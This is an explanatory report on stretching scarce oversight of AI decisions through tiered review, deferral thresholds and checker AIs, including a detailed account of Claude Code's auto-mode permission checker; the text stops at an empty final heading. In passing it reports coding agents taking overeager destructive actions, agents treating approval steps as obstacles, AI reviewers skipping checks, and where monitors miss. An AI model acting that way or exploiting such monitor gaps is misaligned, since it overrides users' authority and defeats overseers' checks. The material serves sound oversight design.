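# Tiered Review and AI Triage: Stretching Scarce Expert Oversight of AI Decisions

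## What layered oversight is and how to measure its capacity

Layered oversight is any arrangement in which an AI system's decisions pass through more than one check, by people or by other AI systems, before or after they take effect. Organisations use it because AI systems can settle claims, read scans and write code faster than qualified people can check the results. Two forms are common. In tiered review, less experienced reviewers handle the cases first, and more experienced reviewers supervise them. In AI triage, a second AI system picks out the decisions that a person should see. An organisation can use both at once.

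*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor what the system does and intervene when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe, so counting the decisions that somebody looked at is not enough to show that it works.

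### Why expert review is scarce

In the theoretical paper *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to decide 10,000 benefit claims a day, and an expert needs six minutes to check one. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours a day. If the agency's experts have 50 hours a day between them, they can check 500 claims, or 5%. They could also spread the 50 hours over every claim, at 18 seconds each, but the checks would be much worse. Naito cites evidence that after patent examiners received promotions that cut the hours allowed per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

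Hiring more reviewers helps, though perhaps not for long. In Naito's model, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year. The 30% is an illustration, and Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit material, such as patents or academic papers. A hospital with a steady number of patients may keep up.

AI companies are the extreme case. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with AI writing most of it, though Anthropic adds that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as its Claude models write it. The gap is wider still in the monitoring of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their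 own. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures from Anthropic's own reports showing that AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts.

Few organisations face ratios like that, but most rely on human evaluation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on it.

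### The path of a case

In a full arrangement, a benefit claim would meet these parts in order:

1. The AI system decides the claim. If it is unsure, it may hand the claim to a person instead, which is deferral.
2. A checker, a second AI system, examines the decision and either flags it or clears it.
3. A first-tier reviewer, who is less experienced, looks at the flagged claim and settles it or passes it up. Passing it up is escalation.
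4. An expert reviewer decides the escalated claims, and may also supervise the first tier.
5. Some time later, an auditor draws a random sample of the cleared claims and reviews those too.

Real arrangements omit some of these steps. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads every proposed code change before it can be merged. Many checks also take place outside the review of individual cases. Gaube and colleagues describe developers who monitor a system's behaviour over time and compliance officers who look at how the whole arrangement runs.

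The order matters because a bad decision can get through at several stages. The checker may clear it, a first-tier reviewer may settle it wrongly, or the expert may approve it. In most designs, nobody sees a cleared case again unless it is selected for the audit sample.

### The rates that describe a check

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, the problem of telling a real signal from noise. A few rates from that field are enough to describe any check, whether a person or an AI system performs it:

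- The base rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong or harmful before any check.
- The catch rate is the share of bad decisions that a check stops, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. They add up to 100%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of good decisions that a check flags.
- The share of flags that are real errors depends on all of the above.

That last figure is easy to get wrong. If 1% of the agency's 10,000 daily decisions are wrong, 100 are wrong and 9,900 are right. Its checker, with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 4%, flags 80 of the wrong decisions and 396 of the right ones, 476 in all. Only 17% of the flags are real errors, despite the low false alarm rate, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. If the base rate fell to 0.1%, the same checker would flag about 408 decisions, and only 8 of them, or 2%, would be wrong.

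For simplicity, this example leaves out the first tier and sends decisions straight to the experts, who can review 500 a day and catch 90% of the errors they see. Without a checker, they would have to pick 500 decisions at random, which would contain five errors on average, and they would catch 4.5 of them. With the checker, they review the 476 flagged decisions, which contain 80 errors, and catch 72. That is 16 times as many, in slightly less time.

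The other 28 wrong decisions still take effect. The checker clears 20 of them, so no expert sees them. Experts review the remaining 8 but approve them.

### Three meanings of capacity

An agency with these results could say that triage had expanded its oversight capacity, which might mean the number of decisions nominally covered, the expert hours saved, or the errors caught per expert hour.

Coverage is the easiest measure to report and the least informative. The agency's coverage has risen from 5% to 100% because the checker examines every decision, but it would also be 100% with a useless checker. Anthropic's code review shows how much coverage and catch rate can differ. The AI reviewer reads every proposed change, and when the company tested it on the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, it would have caught roughly a third. That is well worth having, since good engineers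 had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the payments company Stripe, whose agents reportedly produce more than 1,300 code changes a week. That number doesn't show how carefully anyone read the changes, or whether human review altered a single outcome.

Saving expert hours is a benefit only if quality stays fixed, because an agency could save every hour by ending review altogether. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, in which the system searches a patient's record and answers a question about it. It then calculated how many answers people would have to review for the whole arrangement to reach 76% reliability. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 72.5%, yet GPT-5.4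 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. An AI system's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much expert time it will use, which also depends heavily on whether the organisation can tell which answers are wrong.

Errors caught per expert hour is the best test of the three because expert time is scarce and the experts are there to stop bad decisions. Adding a layer that finds nothing does not improve the figure. In the example, where each review takes six minutes, experts catch 0.09 errors an hour by checking decisions at random and 1.5 by checking flagged ones.

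Catches per hour should be compared only between methods that use the same number of hours. Otherwise, a checker that flagged only the five most blatant errors would score very well, at nine catches an hour, while missing the other 95. *PairAudit* (2026), which tests ways of choosing cases for review on network-intrusion data, uses a fixed review budget. In one test, its method corrected about 328 errors, compared with about 225 for the baseline. Where some errors do much more harm than others, it also makes sense to weight them, for instance by the money wrongly paid.

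Comparable figures from working organisations are hard to find. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the research as mostly either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. The closest match to the benefits example is a simulation by Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. SNAP is the US food assistance programme, and states whose payment error rate reaches 6% will soon have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Experienced staff can double-check some cases before payment, but not all. Chohlas-Wood compared two methods of supporting these checks. The first sends staff the cases that a statistical model ranks as risky. The second combines this ranking with an AI system that flags specific discrepancies in the file. In the median state, getting below 6% cost about seven times as much with risk ranking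 alone as with the combined method.

Much of that advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. The simulated AI flags 80% of the errors detectable from the file, and 80% of its flags are real, compared with 17% in the example above. Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80% of the real errors, while an ordinary check of one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The advantage persisted when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures, but nobody has yet measured them in a benefits office.

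The simulation also shows why a good hourly rate is not enough. Of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below that level, while risk ranking brought 25 below it. If an applicant never mentions a job, the file contains no sign of it, so spending more hours on flags will not find it.

### How the gain disappears

The yield of a single review is the chance that the case contains an error times the chance that the expert notices it. For a random case, the chance of an error is the base rate, 1% here. For a flagged case, it is the share of flags that are correct, about 17%. So the checker makes each review roughly 17 times as productive. When errors are rare, this multiple is close to the checker's catch rate divided by its false alarm rate (80 / 4 = 20). If the two rates are equal, the multiple is one, and reviewing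 flagged cases finds no more errors per review than reviewing random cases.

| Arrangement | Cases experts review | Errors among them | Errors caught | Caught per expert hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 500 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| Checker with 80% catch rate, 4% false alarm rate | 476 | 80 | 72 | 1.5 |
| Same checker, but 20% false alarm rate | 500 of 2,060 flagged | 19 | 17.5 | 0.35 |
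| Checker with 5% catch rate, 5% false alarm rate | 500 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| Original checker, experts catch 45% | 476 | 80 | 36 | 0.76 |
| Original checker, experts approve everything | 476 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

When the checker raises more false alarms, experts find far fewer errors, even if its catch rate stays the same. At a 20% false alarm rate, the checker still flags 80 errors, but it raises 2,060 flags in total, and the experts have time to review only about a quarter of those flags.

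The gain is more robust to inattentive experts. Their catch rate on flagged cases would have to fall below 6% before random review by alert experts did better. Still, halving the catch rate from 90% to 45% raises the number of wrong decisions that take effect from 28 to 64, while coverage stays at 100%. Reviewers may not notice the decline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks not designed to expose a fault.

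AI reviewers can stop checking too. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers learned how often the drafts they received were wrong. When the error rate was 2%, three in four checked nothing, which was arguably sensible given the costs in their instructions. At 5%, 54% checked every line. The result suggests that AI reviewers may also skip checks at an agency with a base rate of 1%, though it is not evidence about human reviewers.

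The figure of 72 errors caught also depends on four assumptions. One is that the load is steady. The 476 flags nearly fill the 500 reviews, and a day with 11,000 decisions would bring 524 flags. Another is that the experts don't develop approval fatigue, although five in six flags are false alarms.

The example also assumes that errors are independent, so a check is no more likely to miss an error that an earlier check missed. This assumption matters most when an agency adds layers. A second checker with the same 80% catch rate would cut the 20 unseen errors to four if its misses were unrelated to the first checker's, but all 20 would remain if both missed the same cases.

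Finally, the agency has to know the checker's miss rate, which its daily records don't contain. If 300 decisions had been wrong instead of 100, and the checker had still caught only 80 of them, the experts would have reviewed 468 flags instead of 476 and made the same 72 corrections. The agency would need to audit a sample of the cleared cases to detect the higher miss rate.

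## Sending a case to a person when the AI is unsure

In the benefits example, a separate checker chose the claims that experts saw. Deferral doesn't need one, because the AI system that decides a claim also produces a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that its decision is right. The agency sets a threshold for this score. Decisions that score above it take effect, and the other claims go to a person.

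Developers can get a confidence score from a language model by using the probability it assigns to its answer, asking it to rate its confidence as a number, or running it many times on the same case and counting how often the answers agree. The choice matters because deferral only works if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

### The deferral rule

An organisation should hand over a case when the expected cost of the AI's error is greater than the expected cost of the person's error plus the cost of the review:

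(1 − p) × L > (1 − q) × L + c

Here p is the chance that the AI is right about this case, q is the chance that the reviewer would be right, L is the cost of a wrong decision and c is the cost of a review. Rearranging gives q − p > c / L, so a review is worth its cost only if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than c / L. If a wrong benefit decision does $200 of harm and a six-minute review costs $10, that margin is 5 percentage points. If experts would be right 90% of the time, the agency should then defer the claims on which the AI has less than an 85% chance of being right.

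If experts never made mistakes, the threshold would rise to 95%. Researchers solved this simpler case first. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on systems that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, Chow's rule is that the system should decline whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is no higher than 1 − c. Later work on selective prediction studied the trade-off between answering more cases and answering them accurately.

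Research on learning to defer also considers how accurate the person receiving the deferred cases is. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) traces this work to Madras and colleagues, who compared the model's confidence with the human's in 2018. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag gave the approach a training objective with a firmer mathematical basis. The system uses past cases answered by both the AI and the expert to learn where the expert is more likely to be right than the AI.

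The rule is hard to apply because an agency knows neither p nor q for a given claim. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) estimates the accuracy at each confidence level from completed reviews. It also accounts for the delay that each extra case adds to a busy expert's queue. In the paper's setting, only an expert review shows whether an answer was right, so an agency that never reviews its confident decisions can't tell whether its threshold is set correctly.

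L also varies between cases. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a case's priority should depend on the chance of an error, how much harm the error would do, and whether a reviewer could fix it.

### A test on fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured most of these quantities on one task. The team, mainly at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team treated the majority label as the correct answer.

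The AI fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into its claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence. On average, about 33 of the 50 runs passed an automatic format check. The most common verdict among those runs became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. The threshold for sending a sentence to people was 0.62. With 33 usable runs, a sentence with a 20 to 13 split would score 0.61 and go to people, while one with a 21 to 12 split would score 0.64 and would not.

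The researchers recruited 475 human raters online and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| A single rater | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of the raters | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with the majority vote deciding deferred sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

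(The study's appendix puts the majority vote at 84.7%, but the AI beats that figure as well.)

Adding people raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. A 10.8-point improvement on 14.6% of the sentences adds about 1.6 points overall, which accounts for the whole rise.

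That rise amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts. At 5.5 ratings each, the 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings, or 61 hours at the raters' average pace. The net gain was roughly one correct verdict for every two hours of rating. In a second wave of the study, individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of the deferred sentences, 6.8 points better than the AI. One rater per sentence would therefore have delivered nearly two-thirds of the gain with less than a fifth of the ratings.

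Reviewers can also make a deferred case worse. The second-wave raters were right on 61.5% of the deferred sentences that the AI had got wrong, but wrong on 28.7% of those it had got right. Over 280 sentences, they corrected about 68 errors and introduced about 49.

The larger limit is that more than half of the AI's errors would have gone unreviewed in a working system, because the AI was confident in those answers. It made about 236 errors on 1,918 sentences (12.3%). About 111 were among the deferred sentences, and the other 125 were among the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident.

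Judged as a checker, deferral flagged 47% of the errors and 10% of the correct verdicts. A deferred sentence was about three times as likely to contain an error as a random one. That is useful, but far less than the 17-fold gain from the checker in the benefits example. The threshold may also do a little worse on new material, because Jain and colleagues chose it using the same sentences they tested it on.

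### What to show the reviewer

After deferral, the hybrid still got about 205 sentences wrong. Of these, 125 were confident errors and about 80 were deferred sentences that the majority vote got wrong. Jain and colleagues tried to reduce the errors on deferred sentences by giving raters help from the AI. The AI was less accurate than the raters on those sentences, so this was not an obvious thing to try.

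The experiment had ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group had no help. Eight groups each saw a different selection from the AI's output, which consisted of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. The last group saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the deferred sentences in five of the ten conditions.

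| What raters saw | All deferred sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

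(The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row.) The other five displays showed different combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence, and none clearly raised overall accuracy.

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that made raters better when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but raters then repeated its mistakes when it was wrong. Deferral makes this problem worse because it sends people the cases where the AI's verdict is least reliable, here wrong about 40% of the time. The quotations may still be useful in those cases, even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

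Raters who saw only the AI's verdict and confidence score also relied on the AI too much, although the scores were fairly accurate and the screen warned that the verdict could be wrong. Even when the researchers offered to double the pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy, those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

All the displays slowed raters down, and quoted evidence was among those that slowed them more. An organisation that measures errors caught per expert hour would therefore see a smaller benefit than one that measures only accuracy.

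The 91.3% result came from a later run, in which 264 people rated sentences with the evidence in view. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided vote in the first wave. But this run was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the improvement probably came from practice.

A third wave supports that reading. By then, the accuracy of individual raters without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Deferring to unaided raters gave 90.3% accuracy and deferring to raters with evidence gave 90.5%, which is no real difference. The full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence had become harmful, lowering individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

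The best estimate of evidence's benefit to inexperienced raters is the six-point improvement in the second wave, where the groups worked at the same time. That would amount to about 0.9 points across the full set. The third wave suggests a benefit close to zero for experienced reviewers.

### Confident errors

Better help for reviewers would not fix the 125 errors the AI made when it was confident, because those sentences were not sent to a person. Even if people had been right about every deferred sentence, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

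Raising the threshold to send people more cases would have backfired in this study. Above a threshold of about 0.74, the hybrid did no better than the AI alone, because raters were less accurate than the AI on the extra sentences. The deferral rule implies that better reviewers would justify a higher threshold, but they would also need more time, and the remaining errors would be sparse because only 7.6% of the confident verdicts were wrong.

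This kind of score can't catch some confident errors at any threshold that still lets the AI decide some cases. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a language model gives the same wrong answer every time. They took each model's standard answer, randomly sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Scoring by agreement, as in the DeepMind study, gives such an error full confidence.

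The researchers measured how often various scores made a random wrong answer look more doubtful than a random right one. Guessing would get 50%. For the model Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a score based on the variation between answers reached 88% when the errors were inconsistent, but only 46% when they were self-consistent. Scores based on the answer's probability, or on the model's own assessment of whether it was right, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

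Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern holds for today's much stronger models, which the study did not test, deferral will catch a shrinking share of errors as AI systems improve, because more of the remaining errors will be made with high confidence.

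When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Adding signals from a second model improved detection in nearly every test, which is a reason to use a separate checker as well as the AI's own confidence.

Referring cases when the AI's confidence is low can also send experts answers that are already correct. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study of clinical trial documents, experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and agreed with the AI on 35 of them, so most of these reviews changed nothing. They also agreed with it on all 24 items in a random sample of the rest. Errors were more common among the low-confidence items, but the random sample was too small to show that the confident answers were safe, since 24 correct answers in a row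 are compatible with an error rate above 10%.

### Methods that promise a level of agreement

An organisation may want to set its threshold so that confident errors stay below a chosen rate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this for AI judges, which are language models that compare two texts and pick the better one. The user states how often the judge should agree with the majority of human annotators, say 85% of the time, and the method finds a threshold to match.

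It works as follows:

1. People label a few hundred calibration cases, 500 in the main experiments.
2. The AI judges the same cases and gives each a confidence score.
3. Starting from a very high threshold, the method looks at the cases above it and counts how often the AI disagreed with people.
4. It then calculates a cautious upper limit on the true disagreement rate, which allows for bad luck in the sample.
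5. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before this upper limit exceeds the permitted rate, here 15%.

The fourth step makes the method stricter than using the observed disagreement rate alone. If the AI disagreed with people on 20 of 200 calibration cases, the observed rate is 10% and the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold passes. If it disagreed on 5 of 50, the observed rate is the same, but the upper limit is about 18%, so the threshold fails. Without this step, the chosen threshold often misses the target on new cases. When Jung and colleagues picked the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 met an 85% target on the calibration cases, GPT-4 met the target on new cases in only 54% of runs.

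The confidence score comes from simulated annotators. The researchers show the model a few examples of one person's past choices and ask it to predict that person's verdict. They repeat this for up to five people and average the results, so the score is low when the simulated people disagree. This score was more reliable than the probability of a single answer or the model's stated confidence, both of which overestimated how often the model was right.

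To save money, the system starts with a cheap model and passes uncertain cases to stronger ones. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict, and an organisation could send the case to a person. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63% of cases. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs, in line with the guaranteed 90%.

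This promise covers only the average over the cases the AI keeps, not any single case or the cases that go to people. It also allows many errors. If an agency's AI kept 6,320 of 10,000 claims under an 85% target, it could disagree with people on 948 of those it kept and still meet the target. A stricter target sends many more cases to people. In one test on the same conversations, the AI kept every case at a 70% target but only 32% of them at a 90% target.

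An AI judge can agree with people and still be wrong. A single majority label hides how much the annotators disagreed, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass humans. The method also covers only choices between two options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which works on judgements with more options, notes that all earlier guarantees for AI judges had this restriction.

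Two assumptions can fail in use. The first is that the calibration cases resemble later cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on the output of some chatbots and testing on the output of others, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. An agency whose rules or applicants changed would face a bigger shift.

The second is that agreement with people rises with confidence. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this does not always hold. They retested the original method on four datasets with two newer sets of models, aiming for 85% agreement. The method should have met that target in at least 90% of runs, but its success rate ranged from 37% to 91% across the eight combinations of dataset and models, and only two reached 90%.

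Jin and colleagues then trained a small neural network to produce better confidence scores, using about 3,000 extra examples for each dataset. Success rates rose in all eight combinations, to between 43% and 95%, but six were still below 90%. A user who relied on the guarantee would often have been wrong about how well the system agreed with people, which is a good reason to test the guarantee on fresh cases of one's own first.

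### Choosing among several experts

When experts have different specialities, a deferral system must also choose which expert gets the case. It seems a larger pool could only help, because the best possible system can ignore any expert it doesn't need.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *When More Experts Hurt* that systems trained in the standard way can get worse when more experts are added. They used two image datasets with labels from real experts. On MiceBone, the error rate of the whole system rose from 15.2% with two experts to 16.7% with eight. On Chaoyang, it rose from 1.3% to 3.4%.

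This happens because training treats "defer to expert 1", "defer to expert 2" and so on as extra possible answers. Each of these options gets a weight equal to that expert's accuracy, and the weights of all the answers are then scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose the right label has a probability of 60% and its closest rival 30%. With one expert who is 80% accurate, these shrink to about 33% and 17%. With eight such experts, they shrink to about 8% and 4%. With such a small gap, the AI has trouble learning which label is right, and its own accuracy falls.

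To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose counting only one expert for each training case, chosen from those who got the case right. The combined weight of the experts then stays bounded however many there are. With eight experts, this cut the error rate from 16.7% to 13.4% on MiceBone and from 3.4% to 2.0% on Chaoyang.

Training the system takes up experts' time, which is a more basic obstacle for an organisation short of experts. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues point out in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) that standard methods need every expert's answer on every training case. In the skin-lesion dataset that Bary and colleagues used, that meant 8,000 labels per expert. At six minutes each, as in the benefits example, every expert would spend 800 hours labelling training data before the system saved any time. DeSalvo and colleagues matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer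 than 40% of the expert answers by asking at most one expert about each case.

Bary and colleagues use conformal prediction instead of training a deferral system. It returns a set of plausible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The AI decides if the set has only one answer, and if it has several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. This took 840 labels per expert on the skin-lesion data, or 84 hours at the same pace, and adding a new expert requires only a sample of that person's past answers. The method was more accurate than the trained systems with two of the three AI models tested, although the experts in that dataset were simulated.

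## A second AI that checks the first and flags cases

A confidence score can't flag an error that an AI system makes with full confidence. A separate checker sometimes can, because its developers can have it check something other than whether the first system's answer is right, such as whether a decision breaks a rule or whether anyone authorised it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user might have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer. A checker that compares the command with the request can flag the mismatch even if the agent was confident.

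Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why OpenAI uses a separate reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, instead of having the agent check its own actions. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run, and developers can test and improve it separately.

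Checkers also differ in what they do after flagging a case. Some block the action and let the first system try another way. Others alert a person, perhaps after the action has taken effect, or pass the case to another AI system. This choice largely determines how much time a false alarm wastes, which may be a few seconds of computing or several minutes of an expert's time.

### The permission checker in Claude Code

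Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before doing either, and users accepted 93% of the requests. In March 2026, Anthropic published the design of auto mode, in which a checker takes over most of these approvals. Anthropic tuned the checker to catch two kinds of error: overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve, and honest mistakes, such as deleting a shared resource that the agent mistook for a test copy.

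Each action goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files. The user's own narrow rules also apply, for instance one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the checker.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, since version control lets the user review them later.
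3. Everything else goes to the checker's first stage, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
4. If it does, the same model receives the same input again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully. If this second stage clears the action, it runs. Otherwise, Claude Code blocks it.

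The instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or skipping a required review. The checker first applies these rules, then applies a short list of exceptions, and finally looks at what the user authorised. It treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix.

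The first two steps are also a form of triage. They save time and money, but a faulty edit inside the project never reaches the checker. The checker looks for harmful actions and doesn't review code quality.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions. The real ones came from its own employees' sessions.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
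| False alarm rate on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions from 850 to 40. The price is a higher miss rate, which follows from the design. A dangerous action gets through if the first stage misses it, or if the first stage flags it and the second stage clears it:

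overall miss rate = m + (1 − m) × c

Here m is the first stage's miss rate and c is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage clears. The second term can't be negative, so a stage that can only clear flags can never reduce misses, and it adds one whenever it clears a dangerous action. The figures for real overeager actions give a c of about 11%. To catch what the first stage missed, the second would have to examine the actions that the first one cleared, which are more than 90% of the total, and this would give up most of the savings.

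Still, the second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms and only 11% of the correct flags. If 20 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would flag about 19 of them along with 848 harmless ones, so about 2% of its flags would be correct. Both stages together would flag about 17 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so 29% of the flags would be correct. The checker in the benefits example had a catch rate of 80%, similar to that of the two stages together, but ten times their false alarm rate.

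Developers accept extra misses because people stop using a check that interrupts them too often. OpenAI accepted a modest drop in the share of bugs its code-review agent found so that engineers would trust the ones it reported. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a similar design for medicine. A mid-priced model would screen most cases, and a stronger one would check the cases it flagged before any reached a clinician, because too many false alarms would overload reviewers.

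The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. It comes from nine missed actions out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30% (a 95% confidence interval). The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, and Anthropic doesn't explain the fraction. If that stage missed three or four, the plausible range is roughly 2% to 18%. The size of the increase is so very uncertain, though its direction is not in doubt.

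The test may also overstate how well the checker works. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the first stage, so the checker could do worse on new ones.

Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who approve every action carefully. It later made auto mode the default, partly because of a study with 1,053 paid testers, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

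### Why the checker doesn't see the agent's explanations

In the March design, the checker received only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's own messages because they might contain a persuasive but wrong argument, for instance that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. Jain and colleagues found a similar weakness in their human fact-checking raters. Anthropic also removed the agent's tool results, such as the text of web pages, because they can contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

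Anthropic compared this input with two alternatives. The checker did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. When the checker received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

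The choice of input also limits what the checker can catch. If the agent cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The checker will also pass an action that looks harmless even if the agent's reasoning reveals a bad intention. Catching that requires a different monitor that reads the reasoning.

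Anthropic has since restored some of the context without relying on the agent's account of it. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation from November 2026, Claude Code itself looks for unsaved project changes before a command that could discard them, and passes the result to the checker. Anthropic also added a check on whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination, because the same command can be routine for one destination and a leak for another.

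### Mistaking vague consent for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the checker treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

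This kind of error is hard to remove because the checker needs to recognise real consent. If it ignored what users said, it would block actions they had clearly requested, as it did when it received only commands. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions, but every version made the checker worse overall.

By November, Anthropic's documentation had explicit rules for consent. The user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval covers only one action unless the user says it is a standing permission. These rules directly address the errors described in March, but they require users to know which detail makes a command dangerous.

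### When a person comes in

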